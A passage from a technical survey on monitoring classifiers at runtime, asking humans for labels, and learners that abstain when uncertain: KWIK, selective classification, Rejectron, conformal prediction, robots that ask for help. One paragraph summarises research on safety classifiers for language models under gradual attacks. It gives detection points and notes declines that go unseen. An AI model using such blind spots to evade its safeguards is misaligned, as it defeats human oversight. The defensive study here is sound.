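| Dataset | Classes at start / in total | Query limit | Distance | Boxes | Softmax | Random |
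|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 / 10 | 3,000 | 10; 0.81 | 10; 0.60 | 10; 0.71 | 6; 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 / 10 | 3,000 | 9; 0.74 | 9; 0.54 | 10; 0.70 | 8; 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 / 10 | 2,500 | 10; 0.75 | 10; 0.61 | 10; 0.53 | 10; 0.41 |
| Traffic signs | 22 / 43 | 1,960 | 37; 0.67 | 38; 0.70 | 34; 0.75 | 25; 0.29 |
| EMNIST | 24 / 47 | 11,280 | 42; 0.81 | 47; 0.71 | 47; 0.69 | 47; 0.39 |

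The distance monitor had the highest precision and sent the fewest queries on four of the five datasets, and its query rate fell as it learned. Some of the other monitors warned more often over time. The researchers suspect that softmax confidence is lower for newly learned classes, which would produce extra warnings.

Traffic signs were the exception: softmax confidence was more precise than the distance score, and the plain boxes did better than the distance score on both measures. *Into the Unknown* calls the precision comparable, but the gap of 0.08 between distance and softmax is larger than the reported spread of either (0.02 and 0.03). The researchers' explanation is that once the monitor knows most signs, a new one is often close to a known one in the hidden layer. A car would be in this situation when the delivery-robot sign appears.

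Retraining the network to pull each class's hidden values closer together let the framework learn 42 of the 43 traffic signs instead of 37, but the precision stayed at 0.67.

Precision is also an awkward measure for comparing these monitors. A monitor that learns fewer classes can look more precise, because a class the network hasn't learned keeps producing errors that are easy to flag. This may explain part of softmax's lead on traffic signs, where it learned 34 classes, and part of the distance monitor's lead on EMNIST, where it learned five fewer than its rivals.

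### Performance when novelties are rare

About half the images in these tests initially belonged to unknown classes, so even a monitor that flagged everything would have started with a precision of at least 0.5. Real roads contain far fewer novel signs. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of novel inputs and 10% of ordinary ones, and the network labels all the ordinary ones correctly. The monitor's precision is 89% if half the inputs are novel but only 7% if one in a hundred is, even though it distinguishes novel from ordinary inputs equally well in both cases.

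A precision of 7% is far below the threshold rule's 0.9 trigger, so false alarms would keep raising the thresholds and make the monitor less sensitive to the few novel inputs that did arrive. The researchers list rare novelties as a subject for future work.

### Accuracy and time after retraining

The next table compares the adapted network with one trained on all classes from the beginning. The times are averages in seconds on a laptop processor.

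| Dataset | Accuracy, adapted | Accuracy, trained on all classes | Retrain network | Rebuild monitor | Adjust monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.97 | 0.99 | 26 | 59 | 39 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.79 | 0.91 | 19 | 45 | 59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 257 | 2,477 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.87 | 0.88 | 228 | 194 | 19 |
| EMNIST | 0.71 | 0.86 | 360 | 347 | 82 |

On MNIST and the traffic signs, the adapted network nearly matched the fully trained one. On CIFAR-10 it was wrong almost half the time. A large gap is not surprising there, because the framework began learning a new class after only 50 labelled images, while the fully trained network had 5,000 per class.

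For deciding whether to use the loop, a network that never adapts is the better comparison. The CIFAR-10 network trained on five classes scored 0.83 on those five. It cannot classify the other five correctly, so it would score about 0.42 on a balanced test of all ten. The adapted network scored 0.54, which is better but still poor.

*Into the Unknown* describes the framework as fast enough to run in real time because processing time averages milliseconds per input. But the delays are concentrated in retraining and rebuilding, which took about 7 minutes for traffic signs and 46 minutes for CIFAR-10, mostly because of a slow method for re-expressing the hidden values. During that time, a system can keep using the old network and monitor, which do not yet reflect the human's answers.

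### Assumptions about the human

The framework assumes an authority who correctly labels any input. The researchers acknowledge that such a person may not exist in some fields, such as medical imaging. A wrong label could do lasting damage because it goes into the training data and may also raise a threshold. If a human mistakenly confirms "no entry" for the delivery-robot sign, the monitor may later accept similar images without asking.

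The experiments also assume that the human replies immediately. In practice, a human could answer in batches, and the researchers note that this would only delay the adaptation.

Even if the human always answers correctly and immediately, the framework has no proved limit on the errors of the whole system. The rules for querying and retraining are supported by experiments, not by theorems comparable to the two propositions about boxes.

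### Errors that raise no warning

The human labels only the inputs that the monitor flags, so the framework can calculate precision only from those inputs, which exclude any errors the monitor missed. It collects data for its accuracy checks during use in the same way, so an unflagged mistake doesn't lower the measured accuracy either.

Suppose two monitors each watch a network that makes 1,000 errors on 10,000 images. Monitor A flags 100 images, of which 90 are errors. Monitor B flags 1,500, of which 900 are errors.

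| | Precision | Errors missed | Effect of the 0.9 trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.90 | 910 | None |
| Monitor B | 0.60 | 100 | False alarms raise the thresholds |

B is much safer than A, but the framework would leave A unchanged and make B more permissive. To tell the two apart, an engineer needs the true labels of some images that raised no warning.

More time doesn't solve the problem. If the network classifies every delivery-robot sign as "no entry" and the distance is always 0.8, the human never sees one, however many the car passes. The framework's statistics don't change, the count of labelled examples stays at zero, and the network never learns the class.

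This difficulty extends beyond active monitoring. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 works in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and noted that true labels are often unavailable while a system is running. Engineers therefore use changes in the inputs or predictions as a proxy for performance.

### Spot checks on accepted inputs

The direct remedy is to have the human label some of the inputs that the monitor accepted. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) designed a loop in which the human labels every flagged input and, with a small probability p, each accepted input. A novel input found by a spot check counts 1/p times in the estimate, to make up for accepted novel inputs that nobody checked.

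Suppose 1,000 novel signs arrive, the monitor flags 900 of them, and p is 10%. The spot checks find about 10 of the remaining 100. Each counts ten times, so the estimated number of missed signs is about 100, or 10% of all the novel signs. Active monitoring would record 900 novel signs found and none missed.

The loop then chooses the most permissive threshold at which the estimated share of missed novelties, plus a safety margin, stays within a limit α such as 5%. (The paper calls these misses false positives, because the monitor wrongly accepts the input as known.) The margin is

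√( (3c / N) × [2 log log(3cN / 2) + log(4L / δ)] ),

where N is the number of novel inputs the human has identified, L is the number of candidate thresholds, and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. The factor c is 1 while the human labels everything and grows when the estimate relies on spot checks. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of missed novelties stays at or below α at all times after an initial period.

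That guarantee requires a lot of labels. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and δ = 5%, the margin alone exceeds 5% until the human has identified roughly 19,000 novel inputs. Until then, the loop sends every input to the human. If one input in a hundred is novel, the human must label about 1.9 million inputs before the system accepts its first prediction. The proof also assumes that the labels are correct and that the mix of inputs does not change. The guarantee limits only missed novel inputs, so it does not limit how often the network confuses two familiar signs.

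*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) uses the same spot checks but also learns a better score from the labels. With fixed scores and CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted 32% to 91% of novel ones, depending on the method and the kind of novelty.

A newly learned score will look better than it is on the examples used to train it. The proof therefore covers a cautious variant that estimates misses only from labels collected after training, and uses a new score only when those labels support a safe threshold. If the kind of novelty changes, the share of misses can exceed the limit until the loop has collected enough new labels. Yamada and colleagues report that these violations are temporary.

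### Looking for a decline across many inputs

Another approach is to estimate the accuracy of the whole system and ask for labels when the estimate becomes unreliable. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) does this for data that changes gradually. At each time step, the method matches the new unlabelled inputs to similar inputs from the previous step. The chain of matches leads back to the original labelled data, which provides an estimated label for each new input.

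The method compares these estimated labels with the network's predictions. If a new input is linked to old inputs with conflicting labels, its estimated label is uncertain. When the average uncertainty passes a threshold, a human labels the inputs that contribute most to that uncertainty. Koebler and colleagues prove that the estimation error stays within a limit, which grows with each step, provided that similar inputs in neighbouring steps have similar labels. The delivery-robot sign would break that condition if it looked like a "no entry" sign. Until a human labels an example of the new sign, every estimated label comes from the old data, so none can be "delivery robot".

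*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, August 2026) applies a similar idea to safety classifiers, which block harmful exchanges with a language model. A small added component uses the classifier's internal values to estimate how likely each verdict is to violate the operator's written policy, and reverses verdicts that are probably wrong. If suspicious estimates become more frequent, an alarm triggers an audit that uses a limited number of labels. The method retrains the component on these labels and tests the result on separate labelled data before accepting it. If no repair passes within that limit, it recommends retraining the classifier itself.

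Sandoval and Topcu simulated ten kinds of attack, ten times each, by gradually adding an unfamiliar category of harmful content. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the attack made up 11.5% of the traffic. Under the test's schedule, about 420 items from the attack would have arrived by then, though not all were harmful and the classifier blocked some. In a separate test of repairs, the loop restored the earlier standard within its label budget in 79 of 100 cases.

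The labels came from a language model applying the policy, so these results do not show how the loop would work with people. Sandoval and Topcu also acknowledge that a decline can go undetected if it leaves the frequency of suspicious estimates unchanged. Active monitoring has the same weakness, but here it applies to the whole stream.

Other recent work reduces the number of queries. *Segmentation Assisted Incremental Test Time Adaptation in an Open World* (2025) considers systems that must discover new classes while deciding about one input at a time. It includes tests with a query budget of 0.5%, a tenth of the usual budget in *Into the Unknown*.

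### From classifiers to controllers

A controller chooses actions, such as opening a valve, whereas a classifier only assigns labels. In the 2023 abstract, Lukina proposes extending monitoring to learned controllers by approximating them with decision trees. A decision tree is a series of simple tests that leads to an answer, so a person can read it and a program can analyse it.

The water tank's controller is already a decision tree with one test, which opens the valve if the level is below 50 litres. Suppose a learned controller replaced it, and the tree that best matched the new controller's behaviour opened the valve below 98 litres. An engineer could immediately see from the tree that at 97 litres, with nobody drawing water, the level would rise to 102 and break the specification. Lukina reports that earlier work used trees in this way to reveal safety weaknesses in learned controllers.

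In the proposed system, a monitor compares the controller's behaviour with a safety specification and reports violations to human operators. After inspecting a failure, the operators may give feedback by changing the specification rather than by providing a label, and the monitor should then adapt to the new specification. Lukina, citing active monitoring, describes this kind of adaptation as efficient for neural networks but only "potentially" possible for controllers whose inner workings are inaccessible.

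Several parts of the classifier loop have no obvious counterpart in control. A human can usually say which sign an image shows, but there may be several acceptable ways to steer through a junction, and the effect of a bad choice may appear only many steps later. A warning that comes after the car has violated the specification can help only with the next journey. The tree is also an approximation, so a proof about the tree applies to the controller only where the two agree. Lukina adds that most research on decision trees, including her own, has aimed at the usual measures of machine-learning performance rather than formal safety.

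## Learners that answer only when they are certain

Active monitoring has no proved limit on its errors. Another line of research starts by requiring that a learner never, or hardly ever, answer wrongly, then works out how often it must say "I do not know". Most of the proofs are short, but they need strong assumptions.

### The KWIK framework

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a framework known by the initials of its title, KWIK. The learner starts with a hypothesis class, which is a set of candidate rules that each give an output for every possible input. One of them is the true rule, but the learner does not know which. Each round then works as follows:

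1. The environment presents an input, which an adversary may have chosen.
2. The learner gives an output or abstains.
3. If it gives an output, this must be within a small distance ε of the correct one. A single larger error makes the whole run a failure.
4. If it abstains, it receives the correct output, so every abstention is also a query to the human authority.

The learner succeeds if the probability of a failed run is at most δ and the number of abstentions stays below a fixed limit, however long the run lasts. Without that limit, a learner could succeed by always abstaining. The inputs need not come from any fixed distribution, so distribution shift alone cannot break the guarantee.

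The framework grew out of research on agents that explore. In the paper's example, an agent repeatedly travels from a start to a goal. Each stretch of road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The true weights are 1, 2 and 0, but the agent doesn't know them. On its first trip it takes the middle route, where four stretches with features (1, 1, 1) cost 3 each and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1, for a total of 13. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit these observations perfectly, but they predict a cost of 14 for the top route, which actually costs 12. An agent that trusts this fit will keep taking the middle route and never make the observation that would correct it.

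A KWIK learner instead checks whether its observations determine the answer. The features (0, 1, 1) equal (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0), so a stretch with these features must cost 3 − 1 = 2, whatever the weights are. No linear combination of the observed features gives (0, 0, 1), so the learner abstains on it and the agent tries the top route next. Each abstention adds a feature vector that is not a linear combination of the earlier ones, so with d features the learner abstains at most d times.

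### Counting queries with a version space

The version space is the set of hypotheses consistent with the data so far. Li and colleagues give a simple algorithm for a finite class H and labels without errors. For each input, the learner computes the output of every hypothesis in the version space. If the outputs all agree, it returns that output. Otherwise, it abstains, receives the correct label and deletes every hypothesis that gave a different one.

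The learner never deletes the true rule, so whenever the remaining hypotheses all agree, their answer is correct. After each abstention, it deletes at least one hypothesis, because some of them disagreed. It starts with |H| hypotheses and never abstains once only one is left, so it abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with the example of a bar. One customer, the troublemaker, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second customer, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner must predict whether a given group will fight. With ten customers there are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that only memorised answers might have to ask about each one. But there are only 10 × 9 = 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the version-space learner needs at most 89 queries.

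### One positive input among a million

For other classes, a learner that answers only when it is certain may have to ask many more questions than a guessing learner would make mistakes. Suppose exactly one of 8 inputs is positive, which gives 8 hypotheses. Until the learner has found the positive input, any input it hasn't seen might be positive, so it has to ask. In the worst case, it sees the 7 negative inputs first and asks 7 times. A learner that guesses "negative" until it finds the positive input makes one mistake and then knows the rule.

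With 20 binary features there are 1,048,576 inputs. The careful learner may need 1,048,575 queries, while the guessing learner still makes one mistake. The problem also arises outside this artificial class, for example with conjunctions, which are rules such as "positive if features 2, 5 and 9 are all present". Li and colleagues note that a guessing learner can identify a conjunction of n features with at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with n.

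A rare hazard has the same structure. If "positive" means that a car must brake, the single mistake may cause a collision. Avoiding that mistake could require a person to answer about a million questions, nearly all of them with "no".

### Trading mistakes for queries

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) allows the learner up to k mistakes. For k = 1, the learner answers with the majority of the hypotheses in the version space if fewer than √|H| of them disagree, and abstains otherwise.

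Before the first mistake, each abstention deletes at least √|H| hypotheses, so there are at most √|H| of them. A mistake means that the minority was right, which leaves fewer than √|H| hypotheses. The learner then switches to the version that never errs, which abstains fewer than √|H| more times. The total is at most 2√|H|, and a refinement reduces it to about √(2|H|). For k mistakes, the limit is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)). The table gives the limits for a class of 1,048,576 hypotheses.

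| Mistakes allowed | Limit on queries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 (about 1,448 with the refinement) |
| 2 | 304 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 80 |
| 20 | 0 |

In the last row, the learner always answers with the majority of the remaining hypotheses. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, and after 20 halvings only one is left.

Sayedi and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with one egg has to start at the bottom and go up floor by floor. With a second egg, they can skip floors until the first one breaks, then test the floors they just skipped one at a time. For 100 floors, the second egg reduces the worst case from 100 drops to 14.

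A learner that is allowed some mistakes declines to answer less often, and the first allowed mistake accounts for most of that reduction. Whether a mistake is acceptable depends on how much harm it would do, and allowing one makes little sense for actions that cannot be undone.

The compromise also requires more feedback. In KWIK, the learner sees the correct label only after it abstains. Sayedi and colleagues assume that it sees the label after every input, even when it answers. Without that feedback, the learner that always guesses "negative" would never discover its mistake and would repeat it every time the positive input appeared. Active monitoring has the same problem with inputs that raise no warning. A limit of k mistakes therefore holds only if someone notices and reports each mistake.

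Suppose a machine has 20 sensors and must stop whenever one that matters is on, but the learner doesn't know which ones matter. Sayedi and colleagues give a fast algorithm for rules of this kind. The learner stops the machine if a sensor known to matter is on, and lets it run if every sensor that is on is known not to matter. Otherwise, it asks whether to stop if exactly one undecided sensor is on, and stops the machine if two or more are. The answer to a query shows whether that one sensor matters. An unnecessary stop shows that none of the sensors that were on matter, which settles at least two undecided ones. Twice the number of mistakes plus the number of queries is therefore at most 20. Every mistake is an unnecessary stop, which an operator is likely to notice, and the machine never continues when it should have stopped.

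The general voting method is slower because it has to count the votes of all the hypotheses, and the number of hypotheses usually grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Training first and answering afterwards

A classifier usually learns from one batch of labelled examples and gets no more labels once it is in use. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) apply the version-space idea to this situation in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Their method keeps every hypothesis that labels all the training examples correctly. It answers a new input only if these hypotheses agree, and otherwise abstains. They call this perfect learning, because the answers are never wrong if the true rule is in the hypothesis class.

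No other method with the same guarantee can answer more often. Suppose another method answers "positive" on an input where two consistent hypotheses disagree. The hypothesis that gives "negative" fits the training data equally well and may be the true rule, so the method could be wrong and must abstain on that input to keep the guarantee.

It remains to be seen how often the method answers. (El-Yaniv and Wiener call this "coverage", but it is the answer rate in the sense used here.) For a finite class and m training examples, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the answer rate is at least

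1 − (1/m) × (0.693 |H| + ln(1/δ)).

If there are fewer possible inputs than hypotheses, the number of inputs replaces |H|. With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the classifier answers at least 93% of inputs and makes no errors. With 1,048,576 hypotheses, the formula requires about 7.3 million examples to guarantee an answer rate of 90%. The corresponding formula for a learner that always answers contains ln |H| instead of |H|, so about 170 examples are enough to keep its error rate below 10%. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that no limit that holds for all classes and distributions can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor.

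For infinite classes, the answer rate can be zero. Suppose the inputs are points on two arcs that bulge towards each other, the hypotheses are straight lines, and the true rule is a line that passes between the arcs. After any number of training examples, the lines consistent with those examples agree only inside two polygons whose corners are training points. Each arc touches its polygon only at those corners, so a new point on the arc lies just outside the polygon, where some consistent line misclassifies it. The method therefore abstains on essentially every new input, even though a learner that picked any one of the consistent lines would soon be right nearly all the time.

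The method does better on some other distributions. If the data come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the guaranteed answer rate for linear classifiers approaches 100% as the training set grows. The method is also easy to run for these classifiers. An engineer adds the new point to the training data, first with a positive label and then with a negative one, each time checking whether a linear boundary can still separate the two classes. If a boundary exists in both cases, classifiers that fit the training data give the new point different labels, so the system abstains.

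Under distribution shift, the learner's answers remain correct on any input, because the true rule is always among the hypotheses that must agree. However, the guarantee on how often it answers was proved only for inputs from the training distribution, so it may answer far less often on others.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows a small share of errors and in return guarantees a useful answer rate for many infinite classes, including linear classifiers. The guarantee holds for arbitrary test inputs, even ones chosen by an attacker who knows the classifier and the training data.

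If a system decides about each input separately and has a fixed rule for abstaining, an attacker needs only one image that it accepts and mislabels. By sending copies of that image, the attacker can push the error rate close to 100%. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the system collect a batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides which ones to answer. Their algorithm, Rejectron, has four steps:

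1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the hypothesis class for a rival that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs.

When the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most a share ε of the test inputs. If it were wrong on more, the true rule would be a suitable rival, because it agrees with h on the training examples and disagrees with it on every error, and the algorithm would have continued. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it is unlikely to reject many ordinary new inputs, which come from the same distribution.

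With n training examples and n test inputs, both the share of errors and the share of ordinary inputs rejected are, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

√( (2d / n) × log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ).

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible combination, which measures how flexible the class is. For d = 10 and δ = 5%, the limit is 17% with 10,000 examples of each kind and 5.9% with 100,000. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in general, and that large numbers of both labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs are necessary.

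The first limit applies to errors as a share of all test inputs, including the rejected ones. If an attacker replaced nearly the whole batch, the system might reject 940 of 1,000 inputs, answer 59 of the other 60 wrongly, and still meet a limit of 5.9%.

The researchers trained classifiers on eight handwritten lower-case letters. Half of one test set consisted of ordinary letters. The other half contained, for each letter, 3,000 copies of one misclassified image, each with a single pixel changed slightly. SelectiveNet, an existing network that can abstain, failed on these copies because its rejections do not depend on the test batch. A simplified version of the researchers' method, which trains a second classifier to distinguish training images from test images, had a low error rate and a low rejection rate on ordinary letters. SelectiveNet did very well on a second test set that mixed in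 capital letters, so using the test batch mattered most when someone was trying to cause errors.

A car at a junction cannot wait for a batch of images to be collected, but a manufacturer could run the algorithm every night on images from its whole fleet. Suppose 2,000 of those images show the delivery-robot sign and the classifier has labelled them all "no entry". Another classifier that fits the training photographs equally well may label them all differently, and a person can then check them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this kind of retrospective use for image filters and lung scans.

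The proof requires the labelling rule to stay the same between training and use. If the question is "Is this a no-entry sign?", the delivery-robot sign doesn't violate this requirement, because the right answer was "no" even before the sign existed. If the ministry changed the meaning of an existing sign, the guarantee would no longer hold.

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) returns to inputs that arrive one at a time. Clean inputs come from a fixed distribution, and an adversary inserts others among them. Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts against the learner only if the input was clean. A learner that knows the clean distribution can keep its mistakes over T rounds to a constant times d log T, while abstaining on an average of at most two clean inputs in the whole run. This limit on mistakes only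 doubles when T grows from a thousand to a million.

No carmaker knows the distribution of all road images. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) counts abstentions in the same way but doesn't assume that the distribution is known. For an unknown distribution, the paper on adversarial injections finds the best possible trade-off between mistakes and abstentions when the adversary chooses its insertions in advance. If the adversary can react to the learner, the paper's results cover a narrower set of classes. With insertions chosen in advance, nearly the same guarantee holds even if the learner never sees the right label after it abstains. This feedback is the reverse of KWIK's, where the learner gets a label only by abstaining, and it would suit a system whose human authority often doesn't reply.

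### When the true rule is missing or a label is wrong

The main guarantees require the true rule to be in the hypothesis class and the labels to be reliable. They differ in what else they need:

| Method | Wrong answers | Inputs | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KWIK with a version space | None | Any | After every abstention |
| Voting with k mistakes | At most k | Any | After every input |
| Perfect selective classification | None | Any, but the answer rate assumes the training distribution | For the training set |
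| Rejectron | At most a share ε of the test batch | Any, in a batch | For the training set |

Suppose two of the 8 inputs in the earlier example are positive, but the learner's class contains only rules with one positive input. The learner requests labels until it finds the first positive input. Its version space then contains a single hypothesis, so it labels the second positive input "negative" with certainty. It never requests another label, so it never receives the one that would reveal the mistake. The KWIK definition requires the limit on queries to hold even when the true rule is missing from the class, although the answers may then be wrong. Li and colleagues list adapting KWIK to this situation as an open problem.

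A traffic-sign classifier is in the same position when it sees the delivery-robot sign, because no hypothesis in its class can return that sign's label. If every hypothesis consistent with the data returns "no entry", the version-space method answers "no entry" without making a query.

A wrong label does similar damage. If the human mistakenly calls the one positive input "negative", the learner permanently deletes the true rule. After six more negative labels, it is certain that the one remaining input is positive, so it is wrong about both that input and the mislabeled one.

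KWIK can handle some random noise, but it then needs many more observations. To learn an unknown probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the learner needs 738 noisy observations, whereas a single exact one would be enough. The calculation assumes that the observations are independent. If a person misreads the same sign in the same way every time, their answers aren't independent, so repeating the question won't help.

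*Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops the assumption that the true rule is in the class. Its method aims to match the best hypothesis in the class on the inputs it answers, including that hypothesis's mistakes. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) explains that the method keeps every hypothesis whose training error is close to the lowest one found and answers only where they all agree. The proof requires a loose definition of "close". With 100,000 examples, a VC dimension of 10 and δ = 5%, the method keeps every hypothesis within 19 percentage points of the lowest training error. Many of those could be poor classifiers, and the method can abstain because just one of them disagrees with the rest.

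Even a small departure from the assumption limits what Rejectron can guarantee. If the best rule in the class is wrong on 1% of both training and test inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that its error rate and its rejection rate on ordinary inputs are both below 3.5%.

### Why deep networks are hard to fit into this theory

The hypothesis class of a deep network is the set of rules it could represent with different weights. The largest traffic-sign network from the verification contest has about 1.8 million parameters. If each could take only two values, the class could contain up to 2^1,800,000 rules. The version-space limit on queries would then be too large to be useful, and the majority vote could make up to 1.8 million mistakes. Rejectron's limit depends on the VC dimension instead, but if that were a million, the limit would fall below 100% only with more than about 53 million examples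 of each kind.

A network with far more parameters than training images can usually fit one additional image with either of two labels. This means that for almost every new image, some hypotheses consistent with the training data disagree about the label, so a learner that answers only when they all agree will almost always abstain. A learner using a smaller network would answer more often, but the network is less likely to include a rule close to the true one.

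Testing can't establish that the true rule is in the class. The German traffic-sign network mislabels some test images, so its current weights don't give the true rule, but other weights might. If no hypothesis in the class fits the labelled data, an engineer knows that the class is too small. But a class with a hypothesis that fits all the data may still lack the true rule, as the example with two positive inputs shows. Labels are also hard to verify when two competent people read a blurred image differently.

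Nobody can store the version space of a deep network, so a practical method has to search for disagreement. Balsubramani describes a test that trains a second classifier that must disagree with the first on the new input, then abstains if the second fits the training data almost as well. The test is exact only if training always finds the classifier with the fewest errors, and Rejectron relies on the same ability. Neural-network training does not guarantee this, so the system may answer when a good rival exists but training has failed to find it.

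## Setting the threshold for asking so that the error rate is bounded

A deep network that answered only when every consistent hypothesis agreed would hardly ever answer. An engineer who can tolerate a known share of errors can instead use labelled examples to measure how cautious the network needs to be. Conformal prediction does this for any trained network and doesn't require the true rule to be in a hypothesis class, but its guarantee holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the labelled examples.

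### Conformal prediction step by step

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version of conformal prediction. The method returns a set of labels instead of a single one, and the set contains the right label with probability at least 1 − α, where α is an error allowance chosen by the engineer, for example 10%. The method needs a calibration set of n labelled examples that were not used to train the network.

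1. For each calibration example, compute a score that is high when the network is badly wrong. The simplest is 1 minus the softmax confidence in the right label.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label. Return all the labels that score no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 traffic-sign photographs and an allowance of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new image contains every label with a confidence of at least 0.15. If the network gives "stop" a confidence of 0.97, the set contains only "stop". If it gives "no entry" 0.55 and "stop" 0.30, and no other label reaches 0.15, the set contains both. If no label reaches 0.15, the set is empty.

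A stricter error allowance needs more calibration examples, because the position in step 2 cannot exceed n. An allowance of one in ten needs at least 9 examples, one in a thousand needs 999, and one in a million needs 999,999. With fewer examples, the method has to return every label.

### Where the 90% comes from

The set contains the right label exactly when that label's score is no higher than the cut-off. Coverage therefore depends only on how the new score ranks among the old ones.

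The proof assumes exchangeability. *Trustworthy Classification through Rank-Based Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) defines a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Photographs drawn independently from one source meet this condition. If the 99 calibration photographs and the new one are exchangeable, the new photograph's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when it is among the lowest 90 of the 100, which has probability 90/100.

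This also explains the n + 1 in the formula. With 100 calibration photographs, the 90th smallest score would give a coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the method uses the 91st. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) shows that tied scores can only raise the coverage.

As Angelopoulos and Bates point out, the guarantee holds however poor the network's scores are, but the scores determine whether the sets are useful. If the scores were random noise, the coverage would still be 90%, but the sets would contain about 39 of the 43 traffic-sign labels on average.

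### Coverage is an average

Suppose the network covers 95% of daytime images but only 45% of night-time ones. If nine images in ten are from the daytime, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The guarantee holds even though the system misses the right label in 55% of the night-time images.

Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simple softmax score tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often. They describe another score, which sums the confidences from the most likely label down to the correct one. An engineer with enough labelled examples of each group can also calibrate each group separately. But according to *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023), no conformal method can in general guarantee exact coverage for each individual input.

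The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. If the 99 photographs are unusually easy, the cut-off will be too low for every later image. When scores have no ties, about 6% of calibration sets of this size give a true coverage below 85%. Using more examples or calibrating for a higher coverage than required reduces this risk.

### From a set of labels to a question

A conformal set leads directly to a rule for asking. If the set contains one answer, the system acts on it, and if it contains several, the system sends the human a query. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied this rule to robots that use a language model to plan. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

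1. The language model receives a text description of the scene and the instruction, and proposes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses among the letters A to E. The probability it assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. (The probability of a whole sentence would depend too much on the sentence's length.)
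3. The program keeps every option whose confidence is high enough to pass the conformal cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the human picks the right option from the set, or stops the robot if it isn't there. A human who picks the fifth option also supplies the missing action.

If the human always helps correctly, the plan can fail only when the set of options lacks the right one. The share of successful plans is therefore at least as high as the coverage. To depend less on which examples are drawn for calibration, Ren and colleagues use 400 examples and a stricter cut-off, so that the guaranteed rate holds for 99% of calibration sets. To guarantee 85%, they calibrate for about 89%.

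The guarantee limits failures as a share of all tasks, including those where the robot asks. Suppose a robot with a 90% success target acts alone in 200 of 1,000 tasks. All 100 permitted failures could be among those 200, so half of its unassisted actions could be wrong. A failure can be harmless, as when the human stops the robot because the right option is missing.

The fifth option lets the planner represent a situation that its own list doesn't cover. The traffic-sign classifier has no such option for the delivery-robot sign.

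### Tasks with several steps

If a robot calibrates each step separately at 90% coverage, a five-step task could fail up to half the time. The steps are also not exchangeable, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one calibration example and score it by the lowest confidence that the model gave to the right action at any step. If this lowest value passes the cut-off, the right action passes at every step, so a single cut-off applied at each step gives 90% coverage for the whole task.

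This requires complete example tasks from the conditions in which the robot will work. Labelling 400 of them took about four hours, compared with an hour and a half for 400 single steps.

### What KnowNo achieved

The researchers tested the method on two physical robots. One sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which appeared in the instructions. The other worked at an office kitchen counter, where its tasks included throwing away whichever item was rotten.

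| | Food sorting, several steps | Kitchen, one step |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans | 76% | 87% |
| Completed tasks | 74% | 76% |
| Steps on which the robot asked | 58% | 67% |
| Correct plans without any help | 41% | 62% |

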